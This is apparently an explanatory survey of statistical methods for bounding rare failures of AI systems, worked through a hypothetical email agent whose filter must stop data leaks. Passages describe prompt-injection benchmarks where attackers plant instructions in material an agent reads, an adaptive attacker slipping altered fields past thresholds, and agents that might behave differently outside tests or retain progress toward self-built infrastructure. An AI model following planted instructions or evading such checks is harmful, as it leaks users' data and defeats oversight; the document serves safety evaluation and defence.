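Suppose 3,000 clean tests have shown that at most one message in 1,000 leaks. If every leak costs $100, the expected loss is at most 10 cents per message. But suppose one message in ten million would send the entire customer database to a competitor, at a cost of $1 billion. The expected loss from such leaks alone is $100 per message, and the 3,000 tests had a 99.97% chance of missing them.

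If losses have no upper limit, no amount of testing can bound the expected loss. There could always be a failure so rare that the test would almost certainly miss it, yet so harmful that the expected loss is still enormous. This is why conformal risk control requires a maximum loss, *B*. After *n* clean tests, its bound on the expected loss is *B*/(*n* + 1). If the worst possible leak costs $10 million and the company will accept an expected loss of $1 per message, it needs about 10 million clean tests. To be 95% confident that one particular filter meets that limit, it needs about 30 million.

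When a single failure could be catastrophic, Jones and colleagues look at the probability of at least one failure over the whole deployment. The email agent writes 73,000 messages a year. To show that the chance of any leak during the year is below 1%, the company would need to show that the failure rate is below about one in 7.3 million. That takes 22 million tests without a leak, which is 300 times the number of messages the agent will write in the year.

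Reducing the maximum loss is often easier. If the agent can open only the record of the customer it is writing to, it can't send the whole database, whatever the filter misses. That part of the safety case then depends on access controls, which engineers can inspect directly.

### Single attempts and long campaigns

Some harms require several steps in a row, and an agent may get many chances to complete them. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies how much a test with no failures rules out in such cases.

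The paper starts with a common way of testing for dangerous abilities, such as whether an agent could set up its own infrastructure. Evaluators divide the task into ordered milestones, place the agent in a prepared state at the start of each one, and run it a few times from there. If every run fails, they have a "clean sheet". Each run is a single attempt at one milestone, but a deployed agent might make a long series of attempts, which the paper calls a "campaign".

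In the model, a success moves the agent to the next milestone. Under *full reset*, a failure sends the agent back to the beginning. Under *full retention*, the agent keeps every milestone it has passed and loses only the attempt. Checkpoints that save some progress fall between the two.

Suppose there are *k* milestones, and an agent makes *B* attempts with the same small probability *p* of passing each milestone. Under full reset, it needs *k* successes in a row, which can start at roughly *B* different points, so the probability of completing the task is about *Bpᵏ*. Under full retention, any *k* of the *B* attempts can be the successes, so the probability is about (*Bp*)ᵏ/*k*!. With four milestones, a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing each and 100 attempts, the probability is about one in 10 billion under full reset and about four in a million under full retention. Doubling the number of attempts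 doubles the first probability and multiplies the second by 16.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this to published results from Phuong and colleagues, who in 2024 tested two Gemini 1.0 models on a task with four milestones. They ran each model ten times per milestone, and every run failed. The calculation estimates how many attempts such an agent could make before we can no longer rule out, at 97.5% confidence, that its chance of completing the task exceeds 1 in 100.

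For full reset, the worst case that the record can't exclude is a success probability of about 8.8% at every milestone. At that rate, forty failures in a row would occur 2.5% of the time, and four successes in a row have a probability of about 6 in 100,000. A run of four could start at 166 places in a campaign of 169 attempts, and the probabilities for those places add up to just under 1 in 100. A more precise, computer-assisted calculation raises the limit to 185 attempts. Under full retention, the same record supports a limit of only 10.

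The gap widens for longer campaigns. To limit the risk to 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts, again with four milestones and 97.5% confidence, evaluators need about 1,200 clean runs under full reset and about 16 million under full retention. An agent that can save files or keep a password it has found retains some of its progress. A developer who assumes full reset should therefore have evidence for it, for example that the system erases everything after each failure.

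Both calculations need a demanding transport assumption. At every point in a real campaign, whatever the agent has already seen or tried, its chance of passing the next milestone must be no higher than in the tests. The tests do not check this assumption, and it could be false if the agent learns from its failures or if the prepared states are harder to work from than the ones it reaches by itself. The model also assumes that no route to the goal skips a milestone.

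A hidden common cause can also violate the assumption. Suppose the agent can pass every milestone in one campaign out of 100 and none in the other 99. Tests on fresh copies will show a 1% success rate at each milestone. For a task with two milestones, multiplying these rates gives a one in 10,000 chance of passing both, but the true chance is one in 100.

The same mistake is easy to make with layers of protection. Suppose one message in 200 would leak, and the company has two filters that each miss 20% of leaks. Each filter alone has a failure rate of one in 1,000 messages. If the filters' misses are unrelated, the pair lets through 4% of leaks, or one message in 5,000. Multiplying the two failure rates would wrongly give one in a million, because both rates already include the chance that the message is a leak. If the filters tend to miss the same leaks, the pair's failure rate is higher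 than one in 5,000. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a result by Bishop and Povyakalo (2020) that, for systems that fail only when every component fails, testing the components separately gives no advantage over testing the whole system if nothing is assumed about how their failures depend on each other.

### Sampling where failures are likely

Importance sampling gets more information from each test by choosing cases that are likely to fail. Suppose most leaks occur in messages with attachments, which make up 1% of the agent's mail. The company can draw half of its test messages from this group, 50 times their share of real mail, and count each failure among them as 1/50 of a failure. If it reweights the other messages in the same way, the average is still an unbiased estimate of the failure rate in real mail, usually with much less random error.

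Kim and colleagues calculate that it takes about 10 million ordinary tests to estimate a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error a tenth that size. To reduce this number, they looked for patterns in the failures of three fairly small language models on school mathematics problems whose names and numbers could be changed. The failures were highly concentrated. In one problem about coloured balls, 82% of the failures of the model gpt-oss-20b occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Their program learned over ten rounds which values led to more failures and sampled those more often. In the best case, it needed 1/156 as many tests as ordinary sampling for an equally narrow interval. For every other combination of model and problem, it reduced the number of tests by a factor of about 17 or less, and for a few there was almost no reduction.

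The method assumes that failures cluster and that the tester can find some of them to learn from. A round without failures gives the program no information to learn from, and Kim and colleagues excluded combinations in which failures were too rare. Their intervals also use a normal approximation, so unlike the Clopper–Pearson bound, they are not exact for a finite sample. The reported intervals did, however, contain the true rate about as often as intended.

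If a company sees no failures in its tests, importance sampling can even weaken the bound. Kim and colleagues mix some ordinary cases into their sample so that they can still find failures in unexpected places. If a tenth of the cases are ordinary, only that tenth is sure to represent unforeseen kinds of failure at their normal frequency. Without further assumptions, *n* tests without a failure then establish only that the failure rate is below about 30/*n*, ten times the ordinary bound.

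*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a related method that creates a deliberately unsafe version of a model, samples its answers, and reweights them to match the original. The method requires access to the model's internal activations.

Eshra and colleagues estimate the probability of rare behaviour in stages, using only prompts and responses. They run a set of prompts, keep those with the most extreme responses, generate variations whose responses are at least as extreme, and repeat. If each stage keeps a tenth of the prompts, three stages reach behaviour with a probability of one in 1,000. They obtained estimates for excessively long responses with as few as 200 runs. But their prompts come from an artificial distribution, and they warn that the results don't show how common the behaviour is in deployment.

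### Adding up the model's own probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Anyone with access to these probabilities can therefore calculate how likely a particular harmful response is without waiting for the model to produce it.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for computing a lower bound on the probability that a model responds harmfully to one prompt. The method searches the possible responses for harmful ones and adds up their probabilities. The bound needs no confidence level, because any harmful responses the search missed could only increase the total. Patterns in the model's activations guide the search. If they are a poor guide, the bound will be lower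 but still correct.

In one experiment, a small Llama model was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, and a response counted as harmful if it named any of three acids. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful responses, so the Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of a harmful response ran from zero to 5.2%. The search showed that this probability was at least 4 in 10 million. For a similar prompt to Microsoft's Phi-4, sampling gave an upper bound of 26.4% and the search gave a lower bound of about 2 in 100 trillion.

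A lower bound like this can refute a claim of safety but can't support one. If a developer claims that a model never answers a certain request, one harmful response with a known probability above zero is a conclusive rebutting defeater. The safety case for the email filter needs an upper bound, which still has to come from sampling. Calculating an upper bound from the response probabilities would require finding harmless responses that together account for nearly all of the total probability, and even 128-token responses can take far too many forms for that.

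### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Jones and colleagues try to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. They measure how likely each test query is to produce the harmful behaviour, even when the answer it received was harmless. The probability might be one in a million for one query and one in 1,000 for another. The highest probabilities in the test then give some idea of how much higher they might go in a larger deployment.

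They convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*. For the ten highest scores in the test, they plot the score against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher, fit a straight line, and extend it. Extreme value theory gives a reason to expect a line. It shows that under fairly general conditions the largest values in a sample follow one of three patterns. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, produces a nearly straight line on this plot.

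When Jones and colleagues used about 900 queries to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test and deployment sizes, 72% of forecasts for the most dangerous query were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is more dangerous than being too high because it gives developers false confidence.

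This method is not distribution-free, because it assumes that the tail keeps the same shape beyond the data. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains a phrase that makes the model comply every time, while all the other queries follow the Gumbel pattern. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of containing no such phrase, and a forecast based on its ten highest scores would then miss the most dangerous queries. The zero-failure bound would still hold, because 1,000 tests without a failure only support the claim that the failure rate is below 0.3%.

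Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They checked forecasts for deployments up to 1,000 times as large as the test, but left estimating the forecasts' uncertainty to later work. A developer could use such a forecast to decide where to test further, but it can't replace an upper bound in a safety case.

### Proving part of the system safe

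Sampling is unnecessary wherever someone can prove that no failure is possible. In *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, Ray and Thakkar (2026) divide a program's possible inputs into regions, use a logic solver to prove as many regions safe as they can, and sample only from the rest.

If the inputs not proved safe have a total probability of *w*, showing a failure rate below *p* takes about 3*w*/*p* tests on those inputs without a failure. For a rate of one in a billion, testing alone requires 3 billion tests. Proving all but a thousandth of the inputs safe reduces this to 3 million, and proving all but a millionth safe reduces it to 3,000. If *w* is no greater than *p*, no tests are necessary.

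The calculation requires exact knowledge of how often each input occurs. Ray and Thakkar's tool also works only on deterministic programs with whole-number inputs. On 126 such programs from a software verification competition, the tool found the exact failure rate for 59. It can't prove much about a large language model, but a company may be able to prove things about the ordinary software around one.

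Suppose 99% of the email agent's messages are fixed replies that the company has approved, and ordinary code checks that each one matches its template and contains nothing else. If the company can prove that this check works and that the templates are safe to send to anyone, only the remaining 1% of messages can leak. To show an overall failure rate of one in a million, the company would then have to grade 30,000 of these instead of 3 million messages of all kinds, which cuts the grading time from 28 working years to 500 hours.

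The company's wait would be no shorter, however. Ray and Thakkar's tool can generate inputs directly from the unproved region, but the email agent writes only two of these less predictable messages a day, so 30,000 would still take 41 years. The company could collect them faster by inventing situations that call for such messages, but it would then need evidence that those situations resemble the ones the agent will meet in real use.

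## What does a guarantee about the average leave out?

Suppose one in 200 of the email agent's messages forwards an old thread to somebody new, and one in five of those threads contains something the new reader should not see. The filter misses it because it scores only the newest text in a message. If the filter never fails on other messages, its overall failure rate is one in 1,000. The company's claim that at most one message in 1,000 gets through with confidential data is then true, even though one in five forwarded threads leaks.

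A random test of 3,000 messages would contain about 15 forwarded threads. If none of them leaked, the company could say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate for forwarded threads is below about 18%. To lower that limit to one in 1,000, it would need 3,000 forwarded threads without a leak, which would take the agent eight years to write at one a day. The overall rate would rise if the agent began to forward threads more often, or if somebody learned to provoke such messages.

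A conditional guarantee holds for a given input or subgroup. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions of how much a drug will lower blood pressure are right for 95% of patients but wrong for every patient under 25.

### Why no method can protect every input

Ideally, the company would have a guarantee for each message. Whatever the agent wrote, the filter's list of possible labels ("leak", "harmless" or both) would include the right one with 95% probability. Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no distribution-free method can offer this and still be useful. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) gives a short proof whose main idea also applies to the email filter.

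Two companies could have identical mail, except that one particular message is harmless at the first and a leak at the second, perhaps because only the first has already announced the price it mentions. If the message is long enough, it has practically no chance of appearing in either calibration set. The calibration data would then be no help in distinguishing the two companies, so the method would have to treat the message the same way at both.

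A distribution-free guarantee has to hold at both companies. The list must include "harmless" at least 95% of the time at the first company and "leak" at least 95% of the time at the second. Since the method can't distinguish the companies, it must meet both requirements at each. A filter that blocks every message whose list includes "leak" will therefore block this message at least 95% of the time, even at the first company, where it is harmless. The same argument applies to every other message that is unlikely to appear in the calibration set.

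On such messages, a method with this guarantee does no better than one that ignores the message and lists both labels 95% of the time and neither the other 5%. For predictions of a number with no upper or lower limit, the intervals must have infinite average length.

Strictly, the theorem covers inputs that have zero probability, and any particular email has a tiny chance of occurring, but this makes almost no difference. If the message has a one in a billion chance of coming up on each draw, the probability that 3,000 calibration messages include it is at most 3 in a million, and the 95% in the argument falls by no more than that. This reasoning doesn't extend to a message that recurs often, such as a fixed reply that makes up a tenth of the agent's mail, but the company can test that message directly.

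Stronger assumptions also avoid the problem. Tibshirani and colleagues point out that the textbook interval for linear regression is valid at every input if the relationship is linear and the errors are normally distributed. Other methods assume that similar inputs have similar outcomes, and approach a guarantee for each input as the data grow. That assumption is hard to defend for an email filter, because changing one letter in the recipient's address can turn a harmless message into a leak.

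### Every subgroup above a given size

The company could ask for less, such as a miss rate of at most 5% in every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of all leaks. Barber and colleagues show that an average miss rate of 0.5% is enough, because a subgroup with a tenth of the leaks and a miss rate above 5% would by itself push the average above 0.5%. With 199 known leaks, the company has to move its threshold from the 10th smallest score to the smallest. To extend the 5% limit to subgroups as small as 1% of leaks, it needs an average miss rate of 0.05%, which takes at least 1,999 known leaks.

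Their main theorem shows that no method can do much better than this. For predictions such as the fall in blood pressure, any method that covers 95% of cases in every subgroup of at least 10% must produce intervals at least 95% as long, on average, as the shortest ones that cover 99.5% of all cases. If the prediction errors follow a normal distribution, the method's intervals must be at least 36% longer on average than ordinary 95% intervals.

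The requirement is so hard to meet because "every subgroup" includes ones that nobody would think of. If the filter misses 5% of leaks, there is a subgroup that consists of the missed leaks and an equal number of caught ones. That subgroup contains 10% of all leaks, and the filter misses half of the leaks in it.

### Subgroups named in advance

A company that names its subgroups beforehand can get useful guarantees for them. If the groups don't overlap, it can run the conformal procedure separately in each one, which gives each group its own threshold. Each group then needs at least 19 known leaks of its own for a 5% miss rate.

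Exact binomial bounds also need a correction for the number of groups. Suppose the company wants to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 in all 20 groups. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% chance of error equally among the groups, leaving 0.25% for each. Each group then needs about 6,000 clean messages, or 120,000 in total, compared with 3,000 for a claim about the average.

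Groups often overlap. For example, a forwarded thread may also have an attachment and go to a supplier. Barber and colleagues handle this by giving each case the strictest threshold of any sufficiently large group it belongs to. How strict the thresholds are depends on the complexity of the collection of groups, measured by its VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases that the groups can divide in every possible way. If the VC dimension is small compared with the number of calibration cases in the smallest group, the thresholds are close to the best that this approach allows. If it is more than about twice the size of the whole data set, a guarantee for only the named groups may need thresholds as strict as a guarantee for every subgroup.

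Several newer methods handle overlapping groups less crudely. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (Lee and Ren, 2025) describes one by Gibbs and colleagues (2025), which fits a threshold that varies with group membership and guarantees the target coverage in each group on a finite list. *Moment-Calibrated Conformal Prediction with Side Information* (2026) cites a bound on how far coverage in a group can stray from the target. With *n* calibration cases and *d* groups that each make up at least 1/*K* of cases, the bound is *Kd*/(*n* + 1). For 20 groups and 3,000 calibration cases, this is just under 7 percentage points if every group contains at least a tenth of the cases. If the smallest group contains only 0.5%, the bound exceeds 100 percentage points and is useless.

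These methods protect only groups that somebody has thought to list. If nobody at the company suspects that forwarded threads are a problem, they won't be on the list.

Lee and Ren propose a guarantee that doesn't depend on such a list. The miss rate varies between neighbourhoods of similar inputs, and they limit its root mean square instead of its average. Squaring gives more weight to the worst neighbourhoods. An average of 5% allows a miss rate of 50% in a tenth of the neighbourhoods, whereas a root mean square of 5% allows it in no more than a hundredth. The guarantee is exact for finite samples, but it doesn't identify the bad neighbourhoods. The method in *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) is more approximate. It transforms the scores to make them more alike across subgroups, which brings coverage in each subgroup near the target when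 the transformation works and the samples are large.

### Separate limits for the riskiest parts of an action

An average can also hide dangerous errors within a single action. An agent that pays an invoice may take the amount from an email, but it should not take the account number from text an attacker has hidden there. Rahman and colleagues therefore sort the fields of each action by role, such as "target" (a recipient or an account), "credential", "command" and "content". They count a violation when outside text changed a field against the user's intent and the wrapper still lets it through.

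Targets made up about 12% of the fields in their data. If all the violations fell on targets, a limit of 1% across all fields would allow about 8% of targets to be wrong. A wrapper that receives only the average loss for each action can't correct this. Rahman and colleagues construct two sets of actions with the same scores and average losses, but the violations affect only targets in one set and only content in the other. The wrapper must behave identically on both, so to keep violations of targets below 1%, it would have to hold the average across all fields to about 0.12%, even when no target was at risk.

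One solution is to apply conformal risk control separately to each role, so that each role has its own limit and threshold. The score measures how much more closely a field resembles the untrusted text than it does the user's request.

The tests used recorded runs of six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two collections of tasks in which attackers plant instructions in material the agent reads. On InjecAgent, a wrapper with an overall limit of 10% kept the overall violation rate at 2.9% but let through every target that the attackers had changed. On AgentDojo, the same limit allowed violations in 10.5% of GPT-4o's targets. With separate limits, there were no target violations in either collection.

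When the limit for targets was 1%, the average violation rate on AgentDojo was between 0% and 0.3% for each of the six models. Some test sets were small, which weakens this evidence. In one set of tests at this limit, the separate thresholds let through no violations for any model, but the Clopper–Pearson upper bound was still as high as 2.1%.

The protection also reduced the share of tasks the agents completed. Without any defence, they completed 35.1%. With separate limits, they completed 9.9% if the wrapper rejected suspicious actions, or 25.2% if it replaced suspicious values with trusted ones. The wrapper interfered with 30.6% of harmless fields.

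Credentials were too rare to support a 1% limit of their own. Each model had between 0 and 22 of them for calibration, and even the model with the most could support a limit no lower than about 6.7% on average. Rahman and colleagues pooled credentials with targets and commands, which made a 1% limit possible for the group as a whole but not for credentials alone. To certify that limit for credentials with 95% confidence, they would have needed about 300 credentials, but all six models together supplied about 91.

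Rahman and colleagues also simulated an adaptive attacker who tried several attacks of kinds absent from the calibration data and chose the least detectable one that worked. Against a limit of 2%, this attacker got 3.6% to 6.5% of targets past a single fixed threshold and none past the separate thresholds. But the score depends heavily on attackers' text appearing word for word in the field. When they removed that clue, the score detected violations worse than chance. Recalibrating kept the violation rate below 0.1%, but only by interfering with 84% of harmless fields.

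Most of the improvement came from sorting fields by role. In all eight tests with new attacks or models, fixed thresholds for each role stayed within the limit without conformal calibration. Calibration helped when the researchers could collect new graded data and reset the thresholds. The sorting also has to be accurate. The violation rate for targets was 1.9% when the researchers gave 10% of fields the wrong role, and 4.5% when they gave 30% the wrong role.

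The guarantee covers only the values of fields, so it doesn't cover an agent that chooses the wrong action, leaves out a step or leaks data through the body of a message. For the email agent, a limit on wrong recipients would be a useful sub-claim, but it would not rule out the agent sending a customer list to the intended recipient.

### Failing sometimes or failing always

Two filters with the same 5% miss rate can also behave differently when the same case comes up repeatedly. One might always miss the same 5% of leaks, while the other might miss any given leak one time in 20 because its language model gives varying answers. If the agent tries to send the same confidential table 20 times, the first filter will block either every copy or none, but the second has a 64% chance of letting at least one through. A test that runs each message once can't distinguish these filters.

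*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, grouped into families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. But when a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, those five succeeded on an average of only 85.8% of families. The best score for consistency was 92.4%, which *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra.

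Each of the five models could solve every family when one success in several tries was enough, so none lacked the ability to answer. Across all 18 models, the rate of succeeding at least once exceeded the rate of succeeding every time by 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. The single-try average also hid a weakness on questions involving visual perception, which accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less on these questions than on questions about text and symbols.

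Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, so the exam concentrates on known weaknesses and these percentages are not failure rates for ordinary use. The distinction still matters for a safety case. If an agent must get all 50 steps of a task right, the company needs the failure rate for the whole task, not for a single step.

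### Failures that the grader misses

A grader that misses leaks also weakens the zero-failure bound. Suppose it detects a share *s* of the leaks that get past the filter and raises no false alarms. If it finds no failures in *n* test messages, the upper bound on the graded failure rate is about 3/*n*, but the upper bound on the true rate is about 3/(*n* × *s*).

With 30,000 clean messages and a perfect grader, the bound is one in 10,000. If the grader recognises only half of the leaks, the bound rises to one in 5,000, and the company would need 60,000 clean messages to bring it back to one in 10,000.

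This calculation assumes that the company knows *s*. In practice it has to estimate *s* by mixing known leaks into the messages and seeing how many the grader recognises. Suppose the grader recognises 50 out of 100. Because both *s* and the graded failure rate are now uncertain, the company can divide its 5% allowance equally between them. At 97.5% confidence each, *s* is at least 39.8% by the Clopper–Pearson method, and the graded failure rate is at most 1.23 in 10,000 based on the clean test. Dividing the graded failure rate by *s* gives a true failure rate of at most 3.1 in 10,000, or about one in 3,200. If the company had only ten known leaks and the grader recognised five, the bound would be about one in 1,500.

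Grading errors can be common even in widely used tests. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The review found that 16 reference answers were incorrect or physically impossible. A grader using such answers would mark some correct responses as failures and could accept wrong ones that match them, so a measured failure rate of one in 1,000 would mean very little.

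Grading errors also affect the choice of threshold. If the company builds its calibration set from leaks that the grader recognised, a 5% miss rate applies only to leaks of that kind, and the filter could miss all the others.

The most serious problem arises when the filter and the grader have the same weaknesses. Suppose both use the same language model, which can't detect a customer list when the names appear as initials. The grader may detect 95% of all leaks and still detect none that get past the filter, because the filter has already blocked every leak the model can detect. Then *s* is zero, and even a million clean messages would give no bound on the true failure rate. The company therefore has to estimate *s* from leaks that the filter is known to have missed, and find those leaks another way, such as having people read a random sample of sent mail or following up complaints from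 recipients.

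## What remains of the guarantee when deployment differs from the test?

The company tested its email filter on October's mail. By December the agent may be serving new customers, writing about new products and reading from a calendar that it couldn't open before. Statisticians call a difference between the cases tested and those met in use a distribution shift. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists many possible sources, including the prompts, the users, the documents a model retrieves, its tools, its policy on refusals and the model itself. Attackers can cause a shift on purpose, and a model may cause one by behaving differently outside tests, but most shifts have ordinary causes. A model's success can also cause one. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument that an effective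 model ought to change the world around it. If the agent answers routine questions so well that customers stop asking them, harder questions will make up more of its mail.

### How much can the failure rate rise?

The total variation distance, *d*, is the largest amount by which the probability of any event can differ between two distributions. "The filter fails" is one such event, so its probability in use can exceed its probability in tests by at most *d*. If tests put the failure rate at no more than 0.01% and *d* is 2%, the failure rate in use is at most 2.01%, which is 201 times the tested figure. The rate would come close to that limit if 2% of December's messages contained calendar entries, which no October message did, and the filter failed on all of them. Further tests on October's mail could lower the 0.01% figure but would not reduce *d*.

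Another bound uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely a case is in use as in tests. If *w* is the largest such ratio for any case, the failure rate in use is at most *w* times the failure rate in tests. This is because the failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of the cases in which the filter fails, and none of those probabilities grows more than *w*-fold.

The table starts from a tested failure rate of 0.01% and shows how differently the bounds respond to three changes in the mail.

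| Change in the agent's mail | *d* | *w* | Limit from *d* | Limit from *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwarded threads rise from 0.5% to 2% of messages | 1.5% | 4 | 1.51% | 0.04% |
| Half of all topics disappear and the others double | 50% | 2 | 50.01% | 0.02% |
| 2% of messages use a tool absent from the tests | 2% | none | 2.01% | none |

Multiplying the zero-failure bound by *w* is equivalent to dividing the number of tests by *w*. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which one group of cases becomes about 21 times more likely while the rest hardly change. Scaling the bound by *w* then has the same effect as making the calibration set about 21 times smaller.

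Companies seldom know *d* or *w*. Before release, they have no deployment mail to compare with the test mail. After release, two samples of email will contain almost no identical messages, so comparing message frequencies directly would make any two months look completely different. Sorting messages by topic allows a comparison but hides any differences within a topic. Small differences also matter. With a tested rate of 0.01%, the company can support its claim of at most one leak in 1,000 messages only if *d* is no more than 0.09%. A new kind of message that makes up 0.09% of the mail has about a 5% chance of not appearing among 3,330 messages, and if it does appear, somebody still has to recognise it as new.

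If the company compared outcomes instead of messages, it would have to measure the failure rate in use, which is what it wanted to predict. This is because the total variation distance between two sets of pass/fail results is the difference between their failure rates.

Both bounds also assume that the filter stays the same. If a supplier replaces the model behind it, *d* and *w* have to cover changes in the filter's decisions as well as changes in the mail.

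### Reweighting the calibration cases

If the company knows how the mail has changed, it can correct for the change. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) shows how to do this when inputs become more or less common but the relation between input and outcome stays the same. The method weights each calibration case by its likelihood ratio, which is how likely that input is in deployment divided by how likely it was in the test.

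Suppose 20 of the company's 199 known leaks are forwarded threads, and it expects forwarded threads to make up 40% of leaks in December. Each of the 20 then counts as about four leaks, and each of the others as about two thirds of one. The threshold depends heavily on the scores of those 20 threads. By a common rule of thumb, the 199 weighted leaks carry about as much information as 100 unweighted ones.

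Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise. Their intervals were supposed to contain the true value 90% of the time. When they created a shift by resampling the data, ordinary conformal prediction covered only 82.2% of cases. Weighting brought coverage back to 90.8% with the true ratios and 91.0% with estimated ones.

To estimate the ratios, they trained a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from deployment inputs. The classifier's odds that an input came from deployment are proportional to the likelihood ratio. This requires deployment inputs, but nobody has to grade them.

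The aerofoil data had only five input variables, and the method is much less reliable for text. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested it on four classifiers that screen text for safety. For three of them, the ratio estimator separated calibration texts from deployment texts perfectly, so it gave every calibration text the lowest permitted weight. Equal weights are the same as no reweighting, so the correction had no effect, and no error message appeared. Compressing each text's representation to 32 numbers raised coverage by 33 percentage points for one classifier and 20.5 for another, but Leong measured this for only one kind of shift.

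Reweighting also can't correct for a change in what counts as a failure. A contractor who was allowed to see a price list in October may have left by December, and sending the same message to the same address would then be a leak. Reweighting can't add missing cases either, so if the calibration set contains no calendar messages, no choice of weights will make it represent them.

Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a similar correction for label shift, in which the frequency of each outcome changes but the inputs that go with it look the same as before. If leaks become twice as common but look no different, the filter still misses the same fraction of them, so its failure rate per message doubles.

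### Giving recent cases more weight

*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that doesn't require knowing the likelihood ratio. The company chooses weights in advance, giving more weight to the cases it expects to resemble the next one, usually the most recent. If cases are independent, the failure rate can exceed its target by at most twice a weighted average of total variation distances. Each distance is between the distribution of one calibration case and that of the new case.

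Suppose the company grades every message and reduces a message's weight by 1% for each newer one. If the distribution drifts by at most 0.01% per message, the failure rate can exceed the target by at most 2 percentage points. After a sudden change, the excess could still be as much as 37 points after 100 new messages, and the limit falls to one point after about 460.

Barber and colleagues tested conformal prediction with a 90% coverage target on two and a half years of Australian electricity data. The ordinary version covered 85.2% of cases, and the weighted version covered 89.0%. When they shuffled the data, the ordinary version covered 89.9%, which suggests that drift had caused the shortfall. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) builds on the same bound to handle graded losses.

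This method is poorly suited to guaranteeing low failure rates, because the excess is added to the target instead of multiplying it. The weights in the example also add up to only about 100 messages, however many the company has graded, so the company can't set a target below 1% without blocking everything. Reducing the weights more slowly would allow a lower target but give old data more weight. Even with the best compromise between the two, a guarantee of one failure in 1,000 is possible only if the agent's mail drifts by less than 1% over a year. Barber and colleagues say that if the new distribution bears no resemblance to the old one, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions.

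### Correcting the threshold after each outcome

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no attempt to measure the shift. Their method sets each threshold using a working target, α_t, and corrects it after every graded outcome:

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here α is the real target, err_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With a target of 5% and the step size that Gibbs and Candès used, 0.005, a miss lowers the working target by 0.475 percentage points and a success raises it by 0.025, so nineteen successes cancel one miss. If the working target starts at 5%, eleven misses in a row push it below zero, and the filter then blocks everything until the working target rises back above zero.

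The proof depends on this limit. When the working target is below zero, the filter can't miss, so the working target rises again. When it is above 100%, the filter blocks nothing, so every leak is a miss and the working target falls. Because the working target can't move far outside this range, the upward and downward corrections must nearly cancel in the long run, which forces the average miss rate towards 5%. The proof assumes nothing about the data, so the result holds even if the mail changes completely every day.

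However, the long-run guarantee can take decades to become tight. After *T* graded leaks, the proof puts the average miss rate within about 191/*T* of the target. To be sure of coming within one percentage point, the company would need 19,100 graded leaks, which would take 52 years if the agent attempted one leak a day. A low target can also make the filter block all mail for days. Suppose the company aims for one failure in 1,000 messages with the same step size, and the first message leaks. The filter would then block about the next 800 messages, or four days of mail.

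In practice the method can adapt much sooner than the proof guarantees. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict the volatility of share prices, with a 90% target. During the 2008 financial crisis, a fixed version failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae, while the adaptive version stayed close to its target. They show results for four shares, chosen because the fixed version clearly failed on them, but report that the adaptive version did well on all 12 they examined.

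A small step makes the method slow to respond, and a large one makes it swing between too strict and too lax. According to *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), the theory suggests matching the step to the size of the changes, which a company can't know in advance. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) lists several later methods that address this problem.

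### Betting on the failure rate

The zero-failure bound requires the company to fix the number of tests beforehand. With a betting argument, the company can check the results after every message and stop testing whenever it likes.

Suppose the company starts with $1 of imaginary money. Before each message, it bets that the message won't leak, at odds that would be fair if exactly one message in 1,000 leaked. If leaks are at least that common, no betting strategy can make a profit on average. The company's wealth then has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, because otherwise the company could stop betting at $20 and end up with more than $1 on average. So if its wealth reaches $20, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Statisticians call such a claim anytime-valid.

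If the company bets everything each time, it reaches $20 after 2,995 clean messages, the same number the zero-failure bound requires, but a single leak leaves it with nothing. Betting half its money each time means it needs about 6,000 clean messages, but it can make up for a leak with about 1,400 more.

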